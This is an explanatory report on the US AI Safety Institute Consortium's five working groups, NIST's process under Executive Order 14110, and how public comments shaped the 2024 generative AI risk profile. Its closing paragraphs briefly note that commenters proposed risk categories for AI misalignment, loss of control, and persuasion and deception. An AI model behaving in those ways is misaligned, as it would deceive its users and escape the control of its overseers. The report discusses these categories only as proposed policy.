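# The working groups of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and what they produced

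## How NIST writes AI guidance and where outsiders can influence it

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of companies, universities, civil-society organisations and public bodies that work with the US government on ways to measure and manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs it, called for members in November 2023. On 8 February 2024 NIST announced that more than 200 had joined, and they divided into five working groups. The consortium belonged to the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST office that the government announced in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and write guidance about them. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups.

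It is hard to tell whether the consortium's hundreds of members changed what NIST wrote. Their names and the finished documents are public, but much of the work in between is not. A company with staff in a working group could also write to NIST as any member of the public could, and some of the best-known members did. Judging the members' influence therefore requires knowing how NIST produces a document, when outsiders can contribute, and what record their contributions leave.

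### NIST and Executive Order 14110

NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, but it cannot compel companies to follow its AI guidance. Its main text on AI, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems.

The wording can still matter a good deal, because voluntary guidance may later become binding. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. It then told officials to take steps towards making those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory. NIST also wanted its guidelines adopted in international standards, according to its *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*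 (2024).

The order also set NIST a list of new tasks. Some fell formally to the Secretary of Commerce, with NIST contributing the technical work. Elham Tabassi, in the slides *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), listed the due dates as NIST's chief AI adviser. The main ones were:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2024 | A report to White House officials on ways to trace, label and detect AI-made content |
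| 26 July 2024 | A companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI |
| 26 July 2024 | A companion to NIST's framework for secure software development, covering generative AI and powerful general-purpose models |
| 26 July 2024 | An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially what could cause harm |
| 26 July 2024 | Guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm |
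| 26 July 2024 | A plan for international work on AI standards |
| Late December 2024 | Guidance on authenticating digital content and detecting synthetic content |

Most of this work was due 270 days after the order was signed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after every date in the table had passed.

Biden's order left NIST largely free to decide how to consult. It required a formal public consultation on powerful models whose trained parameters anyone can download. For NIST's guidelines, it required coordination with other departments, and it generally instructed agencies to consider the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and others "as feasible". The passage on those guidelines does not mention a consortium. In its call for members, NIST (2023) described the institute and the consortium as part of its response to the order and as central to its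 work with industry and other interested parties.

### From request for information to final text

NIST developed its main guidance under the order in five stages: a request for information, a staff draft, a round of public comment, a revision and a final text. This sequence is usual for the agency. NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (2022), sorts its projects into similar stages and lists "Seeking Collaborators" before "Preparing Draft".

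NIST (2023) published the request for information in December 2023, asking for facts and advice on generative AI risks, evaluation, red-teaming, synthetic content and international standards. The questions were fairly specific, such as which harms red-teaming can find and how that depends on the testers' access to a system, whether small organisations could afford to label synthetic content, and how people with bad intentions might get round the labels. Answers could run to 25 pages and were due by 2 February 2024. NIST said in a press release that it would use them to draft guidance, which it would then publish for comment.

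That left respondents about six weeks, including the holidays. On 9 January a coalition of trade groups asked for at least 60 more days in a letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024). NIST seems to have refused, since nearly all the responses it published are dated 2 February or earlier and the latest arrived on 8 February. A 60-day extension would have run into April, when the drafts came out.

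NIST staff and guest researchers wrote the guidance. On 29 April 2024, twelve weeks after the request closed, NIST posted four drafts: the generative AI companion (which it calls a profile), the secure-software companion, a report on synthetic content and the plan for international standards work. In the formal notice that followed on 7 May, NIST (2024) said it had drawn on answers to the request for three of the drafts and on an online workshop on 17 January for the one on secure software. NIST did not name the consortium or any other standing group in the notice.

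Anyone could then comment until 2 June, a window of just under five weeks. Staff revised the texts, with less than eight weeks for the generative AI profile. An internal editorial board approved the final version on 25 July, the day before the deadline. NIST released it the next day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

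Other documents moved more slowly. The Secretary of Commerce first sent the synthetic content findings to the White House as a memo, and in October 2024 NIST was still finishing the detailed public report. Even final documents may be revised, and by then NIST was inviting readers to send suggestions for future versions.

### The four channels of outside input

The oldest channel is the Generative AI Public Working Group, which was open to volunteers. NIST launched it on 22 June 2023, four months before the executive order, and asked people to sign up through an online form by 9 July. Volunteers worked in a shared online space and could choose to help develop the generative AI profile. NIST later listed the group's four main subjects as governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. The list does not show which volunteer proposed what.

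The request for information was open to everyone and is much better documented. NIST refused confidential submissions and warned that everything it received would become part of the public record. Its online list of responses has 242 entries, with senders including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Greenpeace USA, National Nurses United, twenty states writing jointly and thirteen anonymous senders. One response lists the Generative AI Public Working Group among its senders, so the two channels overlapped slightly.

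The same rules applied to public comments on the drafts. NIST lists 82 submissions for the generative AI profile alone. The commenters include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, several universities, Tennessee's attorney general with 13 other states, and private individuals. Outsiders can follow this channel more closely than any other because they can compare the draft, the comments and the final text.

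Access to the consortium's working groups was more restricted. NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organisations to send a letter of interest describing their intended role, their expertise, and the products, data or other technical means they would use. NIST promised to select from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that more than 600 letters had arrived by mid-January 2024.

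Each organisation that NIST selected then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal agency and an outside partner. The consortium's version also contains the terms on intellectual property. Members could contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure, or space for researchers and meetings. Bodies that the law bars from signing a CRADA could join under a separate agreement. Private individuals cannot join under the current rules, which NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* set out in July 2026. An employer's contract must name every employee who takes part, even informally.

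NIST promised in the founding notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but it did not apply the rule for its other written channels, under which each submission becomes public. The list of members went online, but there is no equivalent of the comment list showing what each member told a working group.

### What counts as evidence of influence

The best evidence that the consortium contributed to a document is a credit in the document itself, because NIST is responsible for the text and decides whom to thank. But a document may mention the consortium without crediting it. One example is the generative AI profile, which is named in the subtitle of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It mentions the consortium near the front, in a paragraph headed "About AI at NIST", which says that the agency founded the institute and the consortium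 to continue work begun under the executive order. In the acknowledgements just below, NIST thanks "the community", the public working group and eight named staff members and guest researchers, but not the consortium. Even a credit shows only that a group took part, not which sentences changed because of it.

A statement by NIST elsewhere, such as on a web page or in a talk, that a group contributed is somewhat weaker evidence. NIST knows who helped, but it also has an interest in presenting its consortium as productive, and many of its statements describe plans. Its founding notice made the consortium "responsible for" developing guidelines, benchmarks, red-teaming guidance and tools for authenticating content, a list that closely follows the executive order. In February 2024 NIST announced that the consortium "will contribute" to such work. On 11 June, after comments on the four drafts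 had closed, Tabassi presented a slide that used the present tense, saying the working groups "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the order. Those verbs describe putting finished guidance into practice at least as well as they describe drafting it. Such statements are strong evidence only when NIST names both the document and the contribution.

Members themselves sometimes claim that NIST took their advice. A member may not know what other members proposed or what NIST staff had already decided, and it gains standing from having been heard. Such claims should become rarer, because the CRADA as amended in 2026 allows a member to publicly use only one set text about its role, which describes the consortium's purpose and adds that NIST endorses no product. NIST also asks members to submit opinion articles for clearance before publication. If a member bound by those terms is silent, that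 is very weak evidence of whether NIST took its advice.

The weakest evidence, and the easiest to collect, is a published comment requesting a change that then appears in the next version of the document. One problem is that a consortium member's public comment is not working-group input. ETCentric's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Debuts with 200 Members* (2024) names Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among the founding members, and all three commented on the draft profile. If NIST adopted a point from Microsoft's comment, Microsoft would have influenced the profile by a route open to any citizen, which it could have done without joining the consortium. Its staff may have made the same point in a working group, but the comment cannot show that they did.

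The other problem is that several commenters may have asked for the same change, since many of the 82 submissions came from trade associations and policy groups with common concerns. A match shows that NIST did what a commenter asked, but not which request persuaded NIST, or whether any did. Staff may have already planned the change, and other departments may have asked for it in private.

A revision would be stronger evidence of the working groups' influence if it matched a proposal that appears in a group's own papers but not in the public comments. Checking this requires the papers, but much of the groups' work never became public. That gap also limits what anyone can conclude from a missing credit, since a document that does not mention the consortium may still contain its members' ideas. NIST left the public working group out of its May 2024 notice on the draft profile, then thanked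 the group by name in the final version in July.

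## How the five working groups were set up, 2023 to early 2024

NIST first proposed working groups for the consortium, four in all, at a workshop on 17 November 2023, two weeks after it called for members. When it announced the members in February 2024, there were five groups, which divided the work differently and did not yet have work plans. NIST published the first drafts of its guidance less than twelve weeks later.

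### The four groups proposed in November 2023

NIST's slide deck *A USAISI Workshop* divided the new institute's work into research, implementation and the consortium. It listed guidance on authenticating content under research, and evaluations, red-teaming and risk management profiles under implementation. Its examples for the consortium were more general, such as shared guidance and draft standards. Other parts of the institute were therefore also responsible for several subjects that the working groups later took up.

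Jacob Taylor, the NIST adviser who led the development of the consortium, presented four existing NIST biology consortia as precedents, including Genome in a Bottle, which provides authoritative descriptions of benchmark human genomes. Members of such consortia work together on shared measurement problems before they compete on products. Taylor hoped that a similar arrangement would let companies, public bodies and foreign partners build a "new measurement science" for AI. Such work usually takes longer than helping to draft guidance due in a few months.

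Two other officials then presented the proposed groups: Kamie Roberts, who managed NIST's work under the executive order, and Reva Schwartz, a NIST research scientist. Their four groups and the topics under each were:

- **Generative AI:** its risks and capabilities.
- **Synthetic content:** authentication, detection, labelling and deepfakes.
- **Evaluating AI capabilities:** red-teaming and other methods of testing, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards.
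- **Society and technology:** standards, and putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice.

The groups were to give members a place to exchange information, do joint research and evaluate test systems and prototypes. The officials expected the groups to produce guidelines, tools, methods and best practices, along with testing environments and benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially harmful ones. The officials listed these outputs for all four groups together and gave no dates. They said the approach drew on NIST's experience with the Generative AI Public Working Group.

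### The five groups of February 2024

NIST formed five groups, covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Red-teaming, which had been a topic within the proposed evaluation group, became its own group. Security also gained a group, although it had not appeared in the titles or topics of the four proposed groups. NIST dropped the proposed "society and technology" group. The new arrangement lasted at least until December 2024, since NIST named the same five areas when it described the consortium's plenary meeting that month.

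NIST does not seem to have published a reason for the change. A note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), attributes the five groups to the November workshop but does not explain why they differ from the four NIST proposed there. Participants may have asked for the change, or NIST staff may have made it afterwards.

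NIST likely split red-teaming from evaluation and dropped the broad subject of society and technology to fit its deadlines under the executive order. The order gave NIST separate tasks on red-teaming and on secure software development, both due in July 2024, but no comparable task on society and technology. In its launch announcement, NIST said that the consortium would contribute to priority actions in the order and gave five examples, which match the five groups.

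Some of the work that NIST announced in the consortium's founding notice did not get its own working group. This included guidance on the skills that AI workers need, research on how people make sense of AI, and guidance on how the organisations involved at different stages of an AI system's life depend on one another. Standards did not get a group either, although the order required a plan for international standards work by the same July date.

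The change mattered most to members who specialized in the missing subjects, such as the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who design systems around human abilities. Its representative, Mica Endsley, told Federal News Network that incorrect advice from an AI system can make people more likely to make a mistake than if they had no help. That finding is relevant to evaluation and risk management, so the society could still raise it in those groups, but neither was set up mainly to study how people use AI.

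### Tasks and related documents

The founding notice listed nine tasks for the consortium as a whole. The table matches each group with the tasks closest to its name, with the relevant part of the order, and with the NIST document on the most similar subject. One of these documents, the misuse-risk guidance, is NIST's draft guidelines on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful AI models. The last column is inferred from subject matter, so a match does not show that the group worked on the document.

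| Group | Closest task in the founding notice | Part of Executive Order 14110 | Closest NIST document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management for generative AI | Guidelines, tools and best practices for developing or deploying AI safely | Section 4.1(a)(i)(A): a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework | The generative AI profile |
| 2. Synthetic content | Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content | Section 4.5: a report, then guidance, on tracing, labelling and detecting AI-made content | The synthetic content report |
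| 3. Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, especially harmful ones; test environments | Section 4.1(a)(i)(C): an initiative on evaluation guidance and benchmarks | The misuse-risk guidance, in part |
| 4. Red-teaming | Guidance, methods, skills and practices for red-teaming | Section 4.1(a)(ii): guidelines for red-teaming | The misuse-risk guidance |
| 5. Safety and security | Secure development practices for generative AI, including powerful general-purpose models | Section 4.1(a)(i)(B): a companion to the secure software framework; section 4.1(a)(ii)(A): guidelines on managing the safety of powerful models | The secure-software companion and the misuse-risk guidance |

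The first two groups each match one document fairly well. The other three overlap because evaluation, red-teaming and security are all relevant to whether someone could misuse a powerful model. Even clear evidence that the consortium influenced the misuse-risk guidance might therefore not show which group was responsible.

NIST's web pages on these tasks credit the public working group. NIST says that group's "focused work" on the generative AI profile supported the task in section 4.1(a)(i)(A). More surprisingly, on its page about evaluation and red-teaming, NIST presents the misuse-risk guidance and then says the public working group supported the assignment. By the time NIST published that draft, the consortium had one group named for evaluation and another for red-teaming. The credit may reflect earlier discussions, since testing before release was one of the public working group's main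 subjects. It is still evidence that NIST did not see the consortium as the only source of outside advice on the order, or even as the obvious one to mention.

### Members, leaders and meetings

Staff of any member organisation could take part in the working groups, and there is no sign that NIST limited how many groups an organisation could join. The consulting firm Booz Allen said it would initially support three: capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It offered experience in national security, generative AI and adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

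The LF AI & Data Foundation is the part of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI. According to its members White, Malaika and colleagues, people from its Generative AI Commons community had joined all five groups to contribute to the discussion and "planned deliverables". White and colleagues do not describe those deliverables. They call the second group "Synthetic Data", which usually means artificial data for training or testing models, but NIST's subject was content such as generated images and text, and how to recognise it. The wrong name may be a slip.

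Some members were themselves large groups. MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks for AI, planned to take part through its own AI safety working group. That group had started the previous November, and more than 90 people from 40 organisations had attended its first North American meeting. It hoped to have a prototype safety-testing platform running by mid-2024. The number of consortium members therefore understates how many organisations could contribute ideas to its work. It is also a poor measure of how many did, since members did not have to contribute to any particular document.

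The membership was still changing when the groups began. The first member list from NIST (2024), dated 7 February, lists the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the technology arm of the US trade union federation, as a provisional member. A research group at the University of Illinois also joined provisionally on 8 February, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*. "Provisional" probably meant that an organisation had not yet completed its agreement with NIST. By 11 June, Tabassi put the total at more than 280 members. Some organisations therefore joined after the April drafts came out, or even after comments on them closed.

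NIST does not seem to have published the names of the people who led the five groups. Among the officials who shaped the consortium as a whole, Taylor led its development and Roberts tracked the work due under the order. Without the group leaders' names, it is hard to tell whether the same staff ran a working group and wrote the related guidance. If they did, they could have carried ideas from one to the other without any formal submission.

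The groups apparently worked mostly online. When Federal News Network asked how members dealt with NIST, Endsley said that the consortium was "just starting up" and that most of the work would probably take place on a Slack channel, a shared space for written messages. This was a new member's expectation and may not describe what happened later. NIST also planned for members to host workshops around the country to support the five groups.

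The consortium also had at least one smaller unit, a Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST says in its July 2026 FAQ that it is restarting from the consortium's earlier form. The task group's subject best fits capability evaluations, but NIST does not say there when the task group began or whether it belonged to one of the five working groups.

Money and staff were limited too. VentureBeat reported that members paid $1,000 a year, so 200 organisations would bring in about $200,000. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led AI ethics work at Twitter, told the outlet that the order had given the new institute an "unfunded mandate". The following month Kevin Stine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that new appropriations would include money for the institute. NIST staff had to start five groups while writing the guidance the order required.

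### Confidentiality and publication

Applicants had to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest, which NIST said it would not treat as confidential. Each member then signed the same CRADA with NIST. The agreement let members share proprietary information under legal protection, which affected what the public could later learn.

That protection comes from the federal law on cooperative research, which NIST cited as its authority when it founded the consortium. The law bars an agency from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner under a CRADA. It also lets the agency withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. The protection is useful when a company shows others how it tests an unreleased model.

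It does not fully explain why the groups' suggestions are missing from the public record. A proposal to add a risk to a list or clarify a definition would rarely be a trade secret, and NIST could probably have published many such proposals with the sensitive parts removed. But officials at the November workshop had already qualified the founding notice's promise of openness with the words "where possible".

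The agreement probably also supplied wording for members' announcements. In early 2024 MLCommons announced its membership in almost the same words that NIST made compulsory in 2026. But MLCommons also wrote freely about its own plans, Booz Allen named its working groups, and Endsley described in an interview how the groups would probably work. Either the original terms let members say more than the amended terms do, or NIST did not enforce the original terms strictly.

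On 15 April 2024, a journalist asked NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for the consortium's agendas and minutes, including any from its steering committee and working groups (Feathers, 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). NIST later sent an interim response with documents attached, and the request is now marked as completed.

### The time available before the first drafts

NIST's accounts differ on when the consortium began work. In its 2026 answers, it gives January 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, described itself as a member "as of January 2024" in its response to NIST's request for information, so at least some organisations had joined by then. But NIST accepted letters of interest until 15 January and did not announce the members until 8 February.

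The best evidence of the groups' progress is NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024), which record NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, telling the agency's outside advisory committee that the five groups had formed and that NIST would work with members to develop their work plans. The next day, another law firm note, Mintz's *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* (2024), reported that NIST had not yet announced any concrete initiatives for the consortium.

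When Locascio said that NIST was about a third of the way through the 270 days the order allowed for most of its tasks, 107 days had passed, or about 40 per cent. NIST released the four drafts 75 days later, on 29 April. In that time the groups had to agree on their plans, hold discussions and send NIST usable advice, and staff had to work that advice into the texts and clear them for release. Even if the groups had been fully at work on 1 January, they would have had only 17 weeks before the release.

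By the time of Locascio's briefing, NIST could already draw on the public working group's discussions, the responses to its request for information, and the January workshop on secure software, which about 600 people attended. NIST had also nearly finished pre-release testing of Dioptra, its software for testing the security of machine learning systems, so the new groups could have had little part in its basic design.

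Stine's description five weeks later is consistent with this. NIST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), from a federal advisory board on information security and privacy, record that on 20 March Stine presented the request for information as a source for many of the documents due under the order. For the secure-software companion, Stine cited the workshop and expected a draft soon. Stine also mentioned more than 200 formal collaborations through the consortium, but said they "will support" the institute and the order. The drafts came out 40 days after this presentation.

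Members who wanted to influence those drafts had reason to submit public comments. These were due six days before NIST announced the consortium's members, so members could not count on a working group to deliver their views in time. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) used its response to argue that organisations should manage generative AI risks as part of their general AI governance, without a separate framework. MLCommons also published comments to NIST alongside the announcement of its membership.

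The timing makes it unlikely that the five groups, as groups, shaped much of the April drafts, though it does not rule out some influence. A member could have sent NIST a good paragraph in an afternoon, and people in both the consortium and the public working group could have carried ideas from one to the other. The groups also had 88 more days before the final texts were due on 26 July, but during that time NIST was revising documents whose structure it had already chosen.

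The argument from timing is much weaker for later guidance, because the most closely related groups had time to contribute to it. NIST released the first draft of the misuse-risk guidance on 26 July, 24 weeks after the consortium's launch, and published the final synthetic content report in November.

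## The generative AI risk profile and the reporting template built on it, 2024

The consortium's risk management group had little time to influence the NIST document closest to its subject, the generative AI profile of July 2024. The older public working group had begun discussing the profile the previous summer, and NIST based the suggested actions mainly on that group's themes. The consortium's clearest contribution came after the profile was finished, when members worked on a form for reporting how an organisation applies it.

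### How the profile works

The profile adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or other content. The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation governs by setting policies, responsibilities and limits. It maps by working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. It measures the risks by testing the system, and manages them by deciding on a response, monitoring the system and dealing with incidents.

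Each function has numbered subcategories that describe a desired result. Under Measure 2.5, for example, an organisation should show that its system is valid and reliable. For each subcategory it covers, the profile has a table of suggested actions. Every action has a code, such as GV-1.3-002 for the second action under Govern 1.3, and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. Below each table is a list of the kinds of work involved, such as development, testing or oversight. The final profile has 212 actions under 49 subcategories. Measure has the most actions, with 72, and Map has the fewest, with 39.

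NIST wrote the actions for twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate, and advice on self-harm or crime |
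| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance between groups, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Poor interactions between people and AI, such as relying on a system too much |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information on a large scale |
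| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Hidden problems in data, models or software from other suppliers |

Confabulation, often called hallucination, is an example of how NIST gets from a risk to an action. A language model generates text by predicting likely next words, and a likely sentence can be false. A model may also contradict the user's prompt or its own earlier output, or invent citations that make a wrong answer more convincing. NIST gives the example of a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

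Suppose a hospital wants to use a system that writes such summaries. Under govern, NIST suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and using them to decide whether to deploy the system (GV-1.3-002). Under measure, the hospital would check the sources and citations in the output before and after deployment (MS-2.5-003). Under manage, it would monitor the deployed system for confabulation and evaluate whether that monitoring works (MG-4.1-002). NIST does not specify an acceptable error rate or how many summaries to check, so the hospital would have to decide both.

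Eighteen actions have the confabulation tag, none of them under the map function. But the tags are incomplete. One suggested action under map is to use fact-checking techniques to verify a system's output (MP-2.3-003). Its only tag is information integrity, so a hospital that searched the tables for confabulation would miss it.

### What the public working group contributed

NIST launched the public working group in June 2023 and first asked it to gather input on the profile. NIST planned for the group to support work on testing and evaluation next, and later to explore uses of generative AI in areas such as health and climate change. The group had 2,500 members by the time the draft came out, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

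CIO Dive reported that the group's members provided input on the profile, while JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon* credits the group with developing it. NIST said it planned to combine the group's work with the responses to its request for information, which fits CIO Dive's account better.

NIST says in the final profile that the group limited its focus to four "primary considerations": governance, content provenance (the origin and history of content), testing before release and incident disclosure. It adds that the suggested actions mainly address these subjects, and that the profile leaves out some of the framework's subcategories because of this focus. This is strong evidence that the group influenced the contents, because NIST is explaining the limits of its own document.

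The tables fit that explanation. About three dozen actions, roughly one in six, mention provenance, whereas only four are tagged for environmental impacts. In an appendix on the group's four considerations, NIST also warns that a model's results on exams designed for people do not guarantee that it will be reliable in the same field. The matching action is to avoid drawing broad conclusions from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments" (MS-2.5-001).

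The appendix also names nine people who led the public working group for NIST. Two of them, Reva Schwartz and Martin Stanley, are among the profile's eight authors, which gave the group a direct way to influence the drafting. Schwartz had also helped present the proposed consortium groups in November 2023, so at least one author had first-hand knowledge of both efforts.

The 2023 group thus largely set the scope of the actions, probably before the consortium began. NIST does not say when the group settled on its four considerations, and the group may have kept meeting into 2024. NIST credits the group with those considerations but does not say who proposed each of the twelve risks. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, described the list of risks as the result of consultation with many people in "the working group", presumably the public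 one.

NIST also credits several requests for information. Axios' *AI standards please tech industry tells NIST* (2024) reports that in early 2024 technology companies asked for rules that were not too strict and guidance that drew on their existing practices. The profile is voluntary and flexible, but so was the framework NIST based it on.

The profile's acknowledgements do not mention a role for the consortium, but one comment on the April draft suggests that it may have had one. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group, called the draft a strong foundation for "continued work" on a profile and said that, as a consortium member, it was "pleased to participate in the development of that product". The risk management group may therefore have discussed the draft while NIST was revising it. But SIIA may equally have meant later work, since it closed by saying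 that it looked forward to developing more guidance through the consortium.

### From the April draft to the July text

Between April and July, NIST removed about half of the actions but kept twelve risks. The law firm note Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* gives the draft's total as more than 400 actions. Comments on the draft supply much of the other detail in this comparison:

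| | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 12 | 12, four with new names |
| Suggested actions | More than 400 | 212 |
| Actions with the label "foundational" | More than 315 | None |
| Toxic and hateful content | Part of the risk on bias | Part of the risk on dangerous and violent content |
| Links from risks to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI | Apparently none, judging by SIIA's request for them | Links for every risk |
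| Grouping of the risks | None; NIST asked for suggestions | One optional grouping, in a footnote |

Two of the new names only clarified or slightly broadened the wording. NIST changed "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Environmental" to "Environmental Impacts". The other two new names came from changes to the categories themselves. NIST replaced "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" with "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", and "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" with "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content".

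The loss of the "foundational" label probably mattered more to users. In the draft, NIST had described foundational tasks as the minimum an organisation should do. SIIA objected that no organisation should have to take all 315-plus actions and that the burden could be unreasonable for smaller companies. Murray and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, complained that NIST had applied the label to whole subcategories, and to most of them, so it did little to help readers choose. They wanted NIST to mark individual actions as core or non-core.

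NIST dropped the label from the draft without replacing it. This answered SIIA's objection to a long list of minimum requirements, but did not give GovAI's researchers the ranking they wanted. Both organisations belonged to the consortium.

### Changes that match public comments

SIIA's comment is the closest match in wording to the final text. SIIA asked NIST to tie risks to each system's characteristics, including its architecture, training mechanism, applications and "training libraries". In the final text, NIST says that risks depend on characteristics such as architecture, "training mechanisms and libraries", levels of access to the model, and how people use it. SIIA's comment is a plausible source because training libraries, the software packages that developers use to train models, are an unusual thing to single out.

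SIIA dated its letter 2 June, the day of the deadline, but NIST lists it as received on 3 June. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), NIST might not consider late comments, but it published this letter with the others, so it probably read it.

SIIA also asked NIST to link the twelve risks to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and supplied a table of suggested links. NIST added links, but they differed from SIIA's. For instance, SIIA thought environmental harm fell outside the characteristics, while NIST linked it to safety and accountability. The privacy group EPIC (2024) had made a related request that NIST treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general risks in the framework. Because an industry association and a privacy group made such similar requests, it is hard to credit the change to either one.

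The change to the bias category matches a suggestion from Murray and colleagues. They pointed out that the category overlapped with the one for dangerous or violent recommendations, because both included harmful output, and suggested limiting it to inequality and discrimination. NIST moved hateful content out of the bias category but kept homogenization in it. GovAI was a consortium member, but the researchers state in the comment that the views are their own, not GovAI's.

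A smaller correction is more persuasive because it concerns a specific mistake. The same researchers noticed that a draft action on role-playing exercises, red-teaming and similar tests had the tag "Unknowns", which was not one of the twelve risks. In the final text, NIST kept the action almost word for word, moved it from measure to map, and changed the tag to "Information Security" (MP-5.1-005). NIST staff or another commenter could also have noticed the error, but they missed at least one like it. Another action in the final text has the tag "Civil Rights violations" (GV-1.4-002), which is not on the list either.

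Murray and colleagues also wanted NIST to give more prominence to thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a system. The draft put the action on these thresholds under Govern 4.3, which covers testing and information sharing. NIST moved it to Govern 1.3, on how much risk an organisation will tolerate, where it became the first of the confabulation actions described above. Govern 1.3 also includes an action to plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). The researchers had urged organisations to specify what level of capability would cause them to pause, but NIST did not specify one itself.

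Deleted actions are much weaker evidence, because NIST removed about half of the list and any action a commenter objected to had a good chance of being cut anyway. SIIA objected to an action that included sharing data so others could reproduce results, saying this could expose trade secrets and create security risks. Murray and colleagues questioned whether the technology in another action, which mentioned blockchain and digital watermarks, was mature. Neither action is in the final profile.

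Third-party audits are a somewhat better case, because NIST appears to have dropped all its explicit recommendations for them. SIIA said that several draft actions called for such audits and argued that the methods were still immature. BSA (2024), another software trade association, also asked NIST to revise its advice on independent audits. None of the 212 final actions explicitly recommends a third-party audit, although one suggests independent evaluations or assessments in proportion to the risks (GV-3.2-001).

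NIST had asked for ideas on how to group the risks. Murray and colleagues at GovAI offered three schemes, one of which separated malicious users, other users and the wider AI industry. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, proposed separating risks from the model and risks from its output. A footnote in NIST's final text separates technical faults, misuse by people, and wider effects on society. This grouping looks similar to the GovAI scheme, but NIST says it came partly from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the UK government published in May 2024. Judging by the similarity alone could therefore overstate GovAI's influence.

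All these requests, including those from consortium members, are on the public record. Booz Allen, which had not initially chosen the risk management working group, also sent NIST a comment on the draft profile on 31 May.

### Criticisms of the profile

Even after the cuts, the tables of actions fill more than 30 pages. Gamboa, writing for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, had asked NIST to break the actions into achievable steps and let users filter them by model type. NIST shortened the list instead, and many actions still combine several tasks. GV-1.3-001, for example, lists nine factors to consider when sorting systems by risk.

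In the final profile, NIST leaves organisations to decide which actions apply to them and does not suggest where to start. It explains that the right actions depend on the risk, the system, its stage of development and the people involved. That is reasonable for a document meant for both companies that train large models and organisations that buy finished products. It is less helpful for a small organisation without a specialist, which probably most needs a short list of first steps.

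NIST could have ranked the actions separately for different users. In *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, a guide for people writing new profiles, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends setting priorities for particular audiences and stages of a system's life, for example by grading each subcategory as low, medium or high. In CSET's example for a system operator, monitoring a system in use (Measure 2.4) is a high priority. The generative AI profile has no actions under Measure 2.4, although it covers monitoring under Manage 4.1.

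Some commenters thought that NIST had left out the most serious risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked in *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) for a separate category on misalignment, by which it meant AI systems whose objectives or behaviour do not match what people intend or value. Murray and colleagues proposed six more categories: loss of control, accidents, persuasion and deception, job losses from automation, election interference, and failures that spread because many organisations use the same model.

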